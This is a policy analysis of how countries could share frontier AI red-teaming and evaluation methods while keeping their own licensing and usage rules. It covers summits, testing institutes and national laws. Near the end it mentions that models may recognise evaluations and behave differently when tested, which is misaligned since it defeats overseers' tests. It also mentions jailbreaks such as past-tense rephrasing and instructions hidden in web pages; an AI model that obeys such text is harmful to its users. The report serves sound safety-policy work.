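# Coordinating frontier AI red-teaming and safety processes across countries while licensing and usage rules differ

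## What countries would coordinate, and what exists so far

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Companies in a handful of countries build these models, with the United States and China well ahead, and people in nearly every country use them. A weakness that a developer in California misses will also be in the copy that a bank in Nairobi relies on, even though the Kenyan law that governs the bank mostly doesn't apply to the developer.

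Each government writes its own AI laws, and these laws differ. Some governments have also set up public bodies that test frontier models, and since 2024 those bodies have worked together on how to test. Their cooperation concerns the development process, meaning how a developer builds, tests, secures, releases and monitors a model, rather than what customers may do with it.

### The stages of development

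Development begins with training, in which the developer runs huge amounts of text, code and images through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changes the weights little by little until the network predicts the material well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it.

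The developer then has to test the model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from how it was trained. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A capability evaluation might give the model a hundred known software flaws and count how many it exploits. The count depends a good deal on the tester, because a model does better with clear instructions, suitable tools and several attempts at each problem than with one bare question. Getting a model's best performance out of it is called capability elicitation, and not every test requires it. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises what testers from ten governments agree on, distinguishes tests of best-case performance from tests of performance in expected everyday use, and recommends that evaluators choose their objective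 before designing a test.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries. A red team may pose as a criminal and try to talk the model into writing ransomware, or hide instructions in a web page to see whether the model follows them. A capability evaluation measures whether the model can do something at all, while red-teaming gives an idea of how much effort it takes to make the model do it against the developer's wishes. The red team has to get past safeguards such as training that teaches the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, and checks on who holds an account. In practice, when the red team gets through, the developer fixes the weakness and the red team tries again.

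These safeguards do little if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the filters and train away its refusals. The developer therefore has to protect the weights from its own staff as well as from outside hackers.

At the release decision, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decides who will get the model and in what form. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor how it is used and withdraw it later, but it cannot recall weights it has published for download. Monitoring after release means looking for misuse and testing again as users discover new tricks. Incident response means acting when something goes wrong, for example by finding the cause, closing an account, switching off a feature or warning the people who need to know.

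The stages overlap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' own policies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, and conditions under which a developer would halt because its safeguards fall short. A government that first hears of a model on the day of release has missed the chance to test it during training or before deployment.

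### Process rules, licensing rules and usage rules

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A rule on the development process might require an outside red team to spend 200 hours before release trying to get attack code out of the model, and require the developer to record every success. A licensing rule determines who needs permission to develop, release or sell a model, and on what conditions. Here it might require the developer to hold a ministry permit before selling the model to anyone in the country. A usage rule determines who may use a model, what they may use it for, and what it may say. It might allow only registered security firms to use the model on other people's systems.

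If one country requires the permit and restricts the model to registered firms, and another has neither rule, both can still use the record of the same 200 hours, because the red team's findings do not depend on where the model is sold. This is the basic reason to think that countries could share a development process while still disagreeing about the law.

Testing is harder to separate from national rules than the example suggests. The first country could make its permit depend on the red-team result, and then changing the test could change who gets one. A red team also has to know what counts as a harmful answer. That is fairly easy to decide for attack code but hard for political speech, because a reply that is lawful in one country may be an offence in another, and the test then depends on whose usage rules it follows.

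### Four degrees of coordination

In the loosest form of coordination, governments tell each other what their testers found or how they tested, and a government that receives a report is free to ignore it. Even this is difficult, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous task is itself dangerous. Testers from the ten governments have still not settled what to share and what to withhold, according to the AI Security Institute.

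In a closer form of coordination, countries use a common method, with the same tasks, number of attempts and scoring. Each country still runs its own tests and draws its own conclusions, but the results become comparable. Without a common method, exchanging results may mean little. In 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers led a joint trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and warned that small differences in method can affect results. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the trial.

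Mutual recognition is a still closer form of coordination, in which one country accepts another's test results or certificates instead of repeating the tests. The accepting country keeps its own laws, and may require a higher score than the other country does or reject the model on other grounds. Because it doesn't check the results itself, it has to trust the other country's testers, which it can hardly do without knowing their method.

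In the tightest form of coordination, all the countries follow one rule. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, offers civil aviation as the model. In 1944 governments set up ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, which she says replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single global framework. National authorities still license the airlines.

Harmonisation, in which countries adopt the same rule or method, can therefore mean the second degree or the fourth, so the term is ambiguous unless a speaker specifies which. An arrangement can also use different degrees for different activities. Its members might share a method for capability evaluation, exchange only information about incidents, and not coordinate permits at all.

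### Who tests models for governments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. It is a directorate of the science ministry and grew out of a taskforce for which the government announced £100 million in early 2023 (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page on it. It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and is industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according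 to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The American body is weak for one with so much to do. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the director of NIST became its acting head when its director resigned in July 2026, and it has had no permanent head since. In October, CNA carried a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, but critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that it could also bring pressure to alter or suppress findings.

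Canada, France and Singapore also have government testing institutes. All three institutes published work on evaluation methods in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Outside government, third-party evaluators such as METR test models they neither develop nor regulate.

All of these testers depend on someone else for access. Developers usually decide who gets pre-release access, meaning access to a model before the public has it, but governments can block it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports, citing the Telegraph, that in October 2026 the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

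### From Bletchley to San Diego

International work on frontier AI safety dates from the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, the government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies and issued a guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK government, 2023). The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature", but that national approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes at around the same time.

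Four large developers also agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the British institute that access by late April 2024.

The second summit met in Seoul in May 2024 and produced separate texts for governments and companies. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian government, lists ten countries and the European Union as signatories, but not China. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government highlighted that they included the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February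 2025.

The commitments are voluntary, and they touch nearly every stage of development. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, the signatories undertake to:

- red-team their models, internally and externally, for severe and novel threats;
- protect unreleased weights against intruders and insiders;
- assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
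- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- publish a safety framework that sets all this out.

The twenty signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep a risk below the threshold. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The companies share an outline of a process, so two of them could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

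When METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve signatories had published a framework and six had not, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve published frameworks and found many of their commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could make up a good part of the shortfall by copying one another.

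At the Seoul summit, governments signed a statement of intent that became the founding document of a network of testing institutes, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members, while Kenya joined without signing. The NIST fact sheet lists the members' priorities as safety research, best practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. The members also agreed on a shared scientific basis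 for assessing risk. This work falls within the first two degrees of the scale above.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the same ten members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) gives long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as the official reasons. MLex drew attention to the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

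Four months earlier, Kraus had described a general retreat from the word "safety". The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, the American one had dropped the word, and a G7 statement on AI did not use it. He attributed much of this to the Trump administration, which distrusts AI regulation, especially foreign regulation of American companies, but he also pointed to industry lobbying and to a shift in France's position before Trump's election. American officials have since described their aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026).

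The Network's work seems to have changed less than its name. Testing was a priority from the start and has continued, and in July 2026 the Network completed a first guidance document for third-party evaluators. The purpose of the tests has become less certain. In 2024 the members had a joint statement on assessing risk. By early 2026 the AI Security Institute listed as an open question whether evaluations should use risk models at all, meaning theories of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. This is limited evidence of a change in purpose, since the question came out of discussions with industry and some useful tests, such as public benchmarks, do not try to measure risk. Still, a government hostile to AI regulation can sign up to "measurement", which is probably a large part of its appeal. But members can then agree on how capable a model is without sharing a view of when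 it is too dangerous to release.

An official drawing up or judging an arrangement has to work out which stages of development need common practice, how tightly countries need to coordinate at each stage, and which differences in licensing and usage rules members can agree to leave alone (permitted divergence) without making the common practice worthless.

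## Deciding which parts of development need common practice

Almost any rule a country makes about frontier models has some effect abroad. An arrangement that harmonised every such rule would cover nearly all of AI policy, including permits and speech rules, and few governments would sign it.

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to narrow down which parts of development need common practice. It starts from the view that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that many AI issues don't need it. It then assesses nine policy areas covering data, computing power and models against four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: spillovers, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity and interoperability.

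### Four reasons to cooperate

A spillover is a harm or benefit that one country's rule, or failure to act, causes in another. For example, a bank in Nairobi may inherit a weakness that a developer in California missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), about 65% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China ("notable" includes more than frontier models), so lapses in those two countries are likely to have the widest effects. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. A bank that buys from two American suppliers to reduce its risk may therefore be less protected than it expects.

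Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules. A company may win concessions merely by threatening to move. Lancieri points out in *AI regulation* that both countries and companies can use rules strategically to protect their interests in international competition. A government may also hesitate to slow its own developers with safety measures if it believes other governments aren't doing the same. For frontier models, this hesitation probably has a larger effect than arbitrage, since a developer can't easily move its data centres and specialist staff.

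Testing capacity is uneven because few governments employ anyone who could red-team a frontier model. The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so outside researchers can't rebuild one to check a developer's claims. Countries with large AI industries don't necessarily have more capacity. The American testing body, for example, has a small budget. A common method helps a government without testers understand another government's results, although it doesn't supply testers.

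Interoperability is the degree to which one country's rules and results work with another's. *Position* (2026) argues for technical standards like those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It warns that without them, one jurisdiction may class a system as low risk while another classes it as high risk, so developers face repeated assessments. Confusion about safety is arguably worse than the extra work, because a minister who receives contradictory reports on a model can't tell which to believe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that the same model can yield different conclusions under different risk classifications, benchmarks and red-team tasks.

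Using these factors, Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international action in five areas:

- model evaluations;
- incident monitoring;
- risk management protocols, the procedures by which a developer finds and limits risks;
- content provenance, meaning ways to show where a picture, recording or text came from;
- oversight of compute providers, the companies that supply computing power.

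They find lower or mixed benefits from internationalising data privacy, data provenance (where training material came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partners in the work, recommends handling those four areas nationally, or at least internationalising them less.

The five strong areas overlap heavily with the development process, which supports sharing that process. But the list is coarse, since "model evaluations" could mean the way testers attack a model, the score at which the model counts as dangerous, or both. A government might be willing to share the first but not the second. Permits and usage bans aren't among the nine areas. The four factors are all reasons to cooperate, so a country could find all four present and still lose by joining if the common rule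 suited it badly enough.

### When a spillover is not enough

Rodrik (2020), an economist writing about trade and finance in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*, sets a stricter test for when global rules are needed. He criticizes the habit of inferring that need from the fact that countries affect one another. Highway speed limits, for example, affect the demand for oil and so the price that other countries pay for it, yet nobody proposes a treaty on speed limits. He accepts two clear cases for global rules.

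One is the global public good, which a country can enjoy without leaving less for others and from which nobody can shut it out. Rodrik writes a country's welfare as *u*(*a*, *G*), where *a* is what the country does and *G* is the benefit to the whole world. *G* is a weighted sum of what all countries do:

*G* = γ₁*a*₁ + γ₂*a*₂ + …

The weights γ reflect the countries' sizes and add up to 1. A small country's weight is close to zero, so its effort hardly changes *G*, and if that effort is a burden, the country will do as little as it can. Other countries reason the same way, so the world gets too little of the good. His standard example is cutting greenhouse gases.

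The other case is the beggar-thy-neighbour policy, by which a country gains only to the extent that others lose. Here the home country's welfare is

*w*(*a*) + *T*(*a* − *b*),

where *a* is its own policy, *b* is the other country's, *w* is what the policy does for the home country by itself, and *T* is a pure transfer from the other country, which rises with *a* and is zero when *a* and *b* are equal. The transfer tempts each country to push *a* past the point that would be best for it at home. If the two countries are identical they both push equally far, so the transfer comes to nothing and both have a worse policy than they started with. To apply this to AI, let *a* be how lax a country's testing rules are, and *T* the business it lures from its neighbour. Both countries end up with lax testing, and no developer has moved.

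Most policies fit neither case. Some do no damage to the world as a whole, and others mostly harm the country that adopts them. Rodrik puts the lax American financial regulation before 2008 in the second group. It hurt other countries, but it hurt the United States first. He thinks the regulators' problem was a poor sense of their own national interest, not a lack of concern for foreigners. He also defends a democracy's right to make its own mistakes. The European Union may be wrong to ban genetically modified food, but an international body that overruled it would damage both democracy and its own legitimacy.

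The two approaches disagree on three of the four factors. Dennis and colleagues count a spillover as a reason for international action, whereas Rodrik would first ask whether the country causing it already has enough reason to stop. On arbitrage, he distinguishes a pure tax haven, which only shifts profits on paper, from a country such as Ireland, where low taxes may also affect real investment. By analogy, a country could waive red-teaming if it honestly thought the delay wasn't worth it, but it could not sell lenient registration to companies operating elsewhere. Rodrik also doesn't accept interoperability as a sufficient reason for common rules, because he objects to a style of global governance that would justify any rule that made cross-border business cheaper. The fourth factor, uneven capacity, is a reason to send help, but on either view it is hardly a reason for a binding rule.

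*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes the opposite view to Rodrik's on spillovers, arguing that coordination should extend as far as the external effects do because nothing else can effectively control them. This goes too far as a general principle, since it would again justify the treaty on speed limits.

Still, frontier AI fits Rodrik's exceptions better than most economic policy does. If a model helps someone engineer a pathogen, the harm won't stay in the country whose developer skipped a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing programme costs a country 10 and prevents harm worth 100, of which 4 would have fallen at home. A government that counts only domestic harm won't run the programme. The right to make one's own mistakes is also a much weaker argument when the people harmed live elsewhere and have no vote, and when nobody can undo the mistake, as with published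 weights. On the other hand, a model that gives bad tax advice mostly harms the customers of the company that deployed it, and national law can deal with that.

The disagreement narrows further when binding and voluntary cooperation are considered separately. Rodrik is concerned with binding agreements, and would keep some procedural international obligations, such as openness, hearing those affected and using scientific evidence. A shared test method is much like these obligations, because it requires a government to produce evidence but leaves it free to decide how to respond. The four factors are therefore probably enough to judge information exchange and voluntary methods, but anything that would bind a country's final decision should meet Rodrik's standard.

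### Weighing the benefits against the costs

Four costs of coordination appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: it constrains sovereignty, reduces experiments in regulation, can take long negotiations between countries with different priorities and values, and leaves governments less room to fit rules to their own culture, economy and institutions. Together with the benefits, these suggest a rough decision rule. Countries should harmonise a practice when

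duplicated work saved + harm avoided abroad > cost of an ill-fitting rule + cost of negotiation.

"Ill-fitting" describes a rule that suits one country but not another, or one that is out of date everywhere. "Negotiation" includes agreeing on how to check compliance, since governments are unlikely to sign otherwise.

Two examples show how the rule works. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

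| Proposal | Work saved | Harm avoided abroad | Ill-fitting rule | Negotiation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common red-teaming method | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 13 against 5: harmonise |
| A common list of political statements that models must refuse to make | 2 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 2 against 13: leave to each country |

The red-teaming method scores well because several governments would otherwise pay for much the same attacks on the same model, and because a weakness that one team finds can be fixed for everyone. The list of forbidden statements saves developers a little work, but it suits nearly every country badly. It also doesn't prevent harm abroad in this example, because the reply affects only the country where the user reads it.

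The first verdict is fairly robust. If the method avoided no harm abroad, it would still win by 8 to 5, and if it saved no work, the two sides would tie at 5. To reverse the verdict, the score for harm from an ill-fitting rule would have to rise from 2 to more than 10, which could happen if the method missed a serious danger and everybody relied on it. Smaller changes could also reverse it in combination. Governments might insist on repeating each other's tests anyway, and developers might already catch most weaknesses themselves. If that cut the work saved to 1 and the harm avoided to 2, the method would lose by 3 to 5.

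To reverse the second verdict through harm alone, the common content rule would have to avoid harm abroad worth more than 11. That is hard to imagine for political speech, but other content is different. Just Security describes how governments responded to sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Each country acted on its own timetable and under its own law, and Grok could go on producing the images for users in some jurisdictions. An image made in one country can humiliate someone in another. Suppose a common ban on such images avoided harm worth 6, and governments agreed closely enough for poor fit and negotiation to count for only 1 each against the rule. With the work saved still at 2, the benefits of harmonising would outweigh the drawbacks by 8 to 2. So a usage rule can pass, though in practice governments might disagree about where satire ends and abuse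 begins, which would increase both drawbacks.

An official should compare each proposal for harmonisation with the next looser form of coordination, not only with doing nothing. Suppose that exchanging red-team reports alone brought 9 of the common method's 13 points of benefit, with a burden of 1 point. The net gain would be 8, the same as the common method's after subtracting its burden of 5, so there would be no reason to go further. The 9 is probably too high, since reports based on different methods are hard to compare.

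One country can also end up worse off even when the total is positive. Suppose the country that hosts the developer receives 3 of the 13 points of benefit but bears 4 of the 5 points of cost, because its company has to open up its model and wait for the testers. That country loses 1 point and will refuse, although the others would together gain 9. Rodrik notes that side payments could solve this sort of problem in principle but are hard to arrange. In AI, the payment might be early access to other members' findings or quicker entry to their markets.

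The host country would have to give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, or to the institutions that oversee them, and wait longer before deployment, as Leicht notes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He considers such demands politically untenable at present for both the United States and China. Chatham House likewise finds that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on global AI governance. These are reasons for rating the difficulty of negotiation as high, at least for anything that needs both great powers.

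Common practice can begin without a central authority. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says that no body has the capacity or authority to coordinate these efforts, and expects a network of institutions to continue the work. Relying on a network would make it easier to start, but it also gives more influence to countries that are good at getting others to adopt their frameworks. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, treat the choice between one organisation and many as a separate question, and an official can largely decide what to share before considering it.

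Large companies may also capture the rule-making. Rodrik argues that international banks and drug companies have shaped global rules to suit themselves, so an external rule may strengthen special interests instead of restraining them. The risk seems especially high here because the few companies that would have to follow a red-teaming method also know the most about the models. Expensive standards could favour those companies over newcomers. *Position* warns that standards could disadvantage small firms and firms from the Global South in this way, and proposes open, modular standards with cheap ways to implement them.

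### Sorting the parts of development

The table below applies the two tests and the decision rule to seven parts of an arrangement. The entries are judgements, because no one has measured these drawbacks and benefits. Someone with a different view of how models cause harm would change several entries.

| Part | Main reasons to cooperate | Does it meet Rodrik's test? | Main cost of a common rule | Result |
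|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming methods | All four factors | Largely: any country can use a published method | Everyone may miss the same thing | Common method, with room for extra tests |
| Danger thresholds | Spillovers, arbitrage | Only for severe harm that crosses borders | Countries accept different amounts of risk | Common scale; thresholds mostly national |
| Weight security | Spillovers, uneven capacity | Partly: theft hurts the developer's own country too | Detailed shared rules could help thieves | Common minimum; details stay private |
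| Safeguards | Spillovers, interoperability | Partly: yes for attack code, no for political speech | Countries want to block different things | Common tests of strength; national lists of what to block |
| Incident reports | All four factors | Largely: one warning can serve every country | Leaks of sensitive information | Common categories and quick warnings |
| Licences | Arbitrage | Rarely: only against a country acting as a haven | Loss of control over who may sell at home | National |
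| Usage bans | Usually weak | Rarely | Conflict with national law and values | National, with narrow exceptions |

Incident reporting is a good candidate for common practice because sharing a warning is a small burden compared with the harm of the same failure happening again in another country. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other machines, gives an idea of what members would have to harmonise: categories of incident, compatible records of events, and reliable ways to identify which model and system were involved. If countries can't reliably identify the model and system, two of them could report the same fault without realising it.

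Whether weight security needs a common minimum standard is a close call. A thief can run stolen weights anywhere, so a theft in one country can harm people in others. But the developer loses a valuable asset and its government may lose a strategic advantage, so both already have strong reasons to prevent theft, and Rodrik's argument about financial regulation applies quite well. The case for a common minimum is that developers and their governments would ignore the harm to people in other countries, and that some governments want to protect weights but don't know how.

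Safeguards are only partly suited to common practice, because countries agree about blocking ransomware but not about blocking insults to a head of state. Testers can use much the same tricks against both kinds of filter. It therefore makes sense for countries to share ways of measuring how hard a safeguard is to break, and for each to decide what it should block beyond a short list of dangers that all members recognise.

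### A common method without a common threshold

A method is a way of measuring, and a threshold is the result at which somebody must act. Suppose two countries give a model the same 100 hacking tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts, and it completes 60. If one country requires extra safeguards from 50 completed tasks upwards and the other from 70, only the first will require them for this model, even though both followed the common method and got the same result.

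Countries can share test methods without agreeing on thresholds, but a shared threshold means little if the methods differ. If two countries both set a threshold of 60 tasks but use different tasks, a model could pass in one and fail in the other. An arrangement can therefore begin with common methods and add common thresholds later, if at all.

Countries may have good reasons to keep their own thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects acceptable levels of risk to vary between regions, as institutions, culture and politics do. A country with a strong public health service might tolerate a model that worries a neighbour whose service is weak. Science also offers little basis for a common threshold, because there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

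The case for a common threshold is that a strict country may gain little from being strict alone. How much it gains depends on how the model is released. If a developer keeps the model on its own servers, the strict country can at least try to block the service. If the developer publishes the weights under a lenient country's rules, people in the strict country can download them, and criminals elsewhere can use them against it. So a common threshold for publishing the weights of very dangerous models comes closest to meeting Rodrik's test. It is also the common practice from which countries that favour open models have the most to lose.

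Countries could also share a risk scale, which would go further than a common testing method but not as far as a common threshold. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries coordinate their risk classifications, modeled on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the UN's nuclear agency runs. The nuclear scale gives governments a shared vocabulary for how serious an event is. It rates events that have already happened, whereas an AI scale would have to rate what a model might do, which is much harder. Even so, "level 4" could mean the same thing in Seoul and Ottawa while each government decided what a developer must do at that level.

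Countries using such a scale would need to say what they were rating. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* recommends distinguishing a model's inherent harmful capabilities from the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. One country may base its threshold on the inherent capabilities because it expects someone to get around the safeguards, while another may base its threshold on the remaining risk. Both countries can use a shared method if testers report the two results separately.

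### Lost experiments, early standards and shared blind spots

There are serious objections even to a common method without a common threshold. Ten countries that red-team in different ways may discover something they would miss if they all followed one manual, and harmonisation gives up some of that variety. But countries learn from each other's experiments only if they can compare them. If one team finds twelve weaknesses in a model and another finds three, the first may have a better method, or it may just have had more time and better tools. Common rules on what to record would make the experiments more informative, but a common list of permitted attacks would tend to stop countries from experimenting.

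A harder objection is that the science isn't ready. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* questions whether red-teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. Outcomes can depend heavily on who is in the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has. A standard that fixed all of these today might produce consistent results that are still wrong.

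Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators should write highly specific requirements only if they understand the risk well and know which behaviour would reduce it. They consider the risks of frontier AI poorly understood and many safety practices immature, so they recommend starting mostly with broad principles, closely overseeing how developers apply them, and moving towards specific rules over time. They don't assume that regulation always moves in that direction. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and unable to prevent major accidents.

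That advice concerns national regulation and is harder to apply to an international method. Under a principle such as "red-team the model adequately", ten testers can do ten different things, and their results won't be comparable. The method should probably specify what testers report but leave the choice of attacks open. Testers already know enough to agree that a report should state the hours spent, the tools, the number of attempts and the form of access, but not enough to agree on which attacks will matter next year.

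Revising a common standard matters as much as writing it. Schuett and colleagues warn that even voluntary standards can be slow to update when many parties have to agree, and an international standard has more parties than most. In the invented example above, the benefits of the red-teaming method exceeded its costs by 8. If the cost of a poor fit grew by 2 for each year without revision, that margin would be gone after four years. Frontier models change so much from month to month that it would probably disappear sooner.

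The last objection is that a shared test has a shared blind spot. Suppose any one test has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous weakness. If three countries run independent tests, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all run the same test and it fails for the same reason each time, the chance is still 30%, and when it does fail, the governments feel safer because they have three clean reports. Real tests fall between these extremes, because testers read the same papers and try similar tricks.

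If every government used the same test, they would all miss whatever it left out. Researchers have got past models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and a test without such requests would have missed that weakness in every country that used it. A single test would also give developers more reason to tune their models to it, and it might be easier for models to recognise. Models are getting better at recognising some evaluations and may behave differently when they do.

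An arrangement can reduce the danger by sharing a core of tests and asking members to add their own if they can, without showing them to developers in advance. The extra tests would reduce the work saved, but if they cut it from 8 to 5 in the example, the method would still come out ahead by 10 to 5, and it might well avoid more harm. The right size for the core depends on the members. Governments with few testers would want a large one, since it may be all they have, while the few with strong institutes can do more good by testing what the others haven't.

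## Deciding what each country can settle for itself

Licences and usage bans are mostly national matters when sorted by costs and benefits. But legislators often put testing duties, permits and bans on content into the same statute, so whether the members of an arrangement can accept a difference between their laws depends on what the particular rule makes a developer do.

### The rules in December 2026

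Most of these laws cover models based on their training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train them. Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, but the developer knows it before anyone tests the model.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the European regime up to June 2026, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. By those estimates, a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered about eighteen models, and raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would have left only three. Both counts are probably too low, since developers seldom publish the number of operations.

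| Rules | Models covered | Permission before release | Testing required | Banned uses | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order | Models designated for their hacking ability | No; voluntary government access for up to 30 days | None; voluntary classified tests | None of its own | No one, as it is voluntary |
| California and New York | Above 10²⁶, if the developer's revenue is at least $500 million | No | Risk assessment; outside evaluators optional | None in these laws | State attorneys general |
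| EU | From 10²⁵, or by designation | No, but the Commission can restrict access | Evaluation and risk assessment | A list, including social scoring | The AI Office for models; mostly national authorities for uses |
| South Korea | About 10²⁶, with capability and social impact | No | Risk assessment | No list | Science ministry |
| China | Generative services open to the public | In effect, yes | Security assessment, including political content | Content that Chinese law forbids | Cyberspace Administration |
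| UK | None specifically | No | None; voluntary tests by AISI | Only under general law | Existing regulators |

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under 2023 rules, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, adds that a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a special tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ operations. The article also mentions tests for extreme risks before release, but these come from a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab, a research body and not a regulator.

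The UK has the best-funded testing institute of the five, but it has no law on frontier models for the institute to apply. According to Chatham House, the government promised AI regulation and then focused on attracting American investment. British regulators can still act on particular uses of AI under general laws such as the Online Safety Act.

### The American order and the unpublished framework

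The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. Federal policy rests on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main role to the security agencies. They develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to designate "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public may wait longer. The order expressly does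 not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a rejected draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they apparently met the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported its completion in early August, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a set of cybersecurity assessments. The White House kept the document secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question in *The Many Open Questions*. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an Axios report, based on three sources,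 that open-source models are exempt and that a developer's own employees can make only limited use of a new model during the 30 days. If this second-hand account is right, the framework affects how a developer works as well as when it can release a model.

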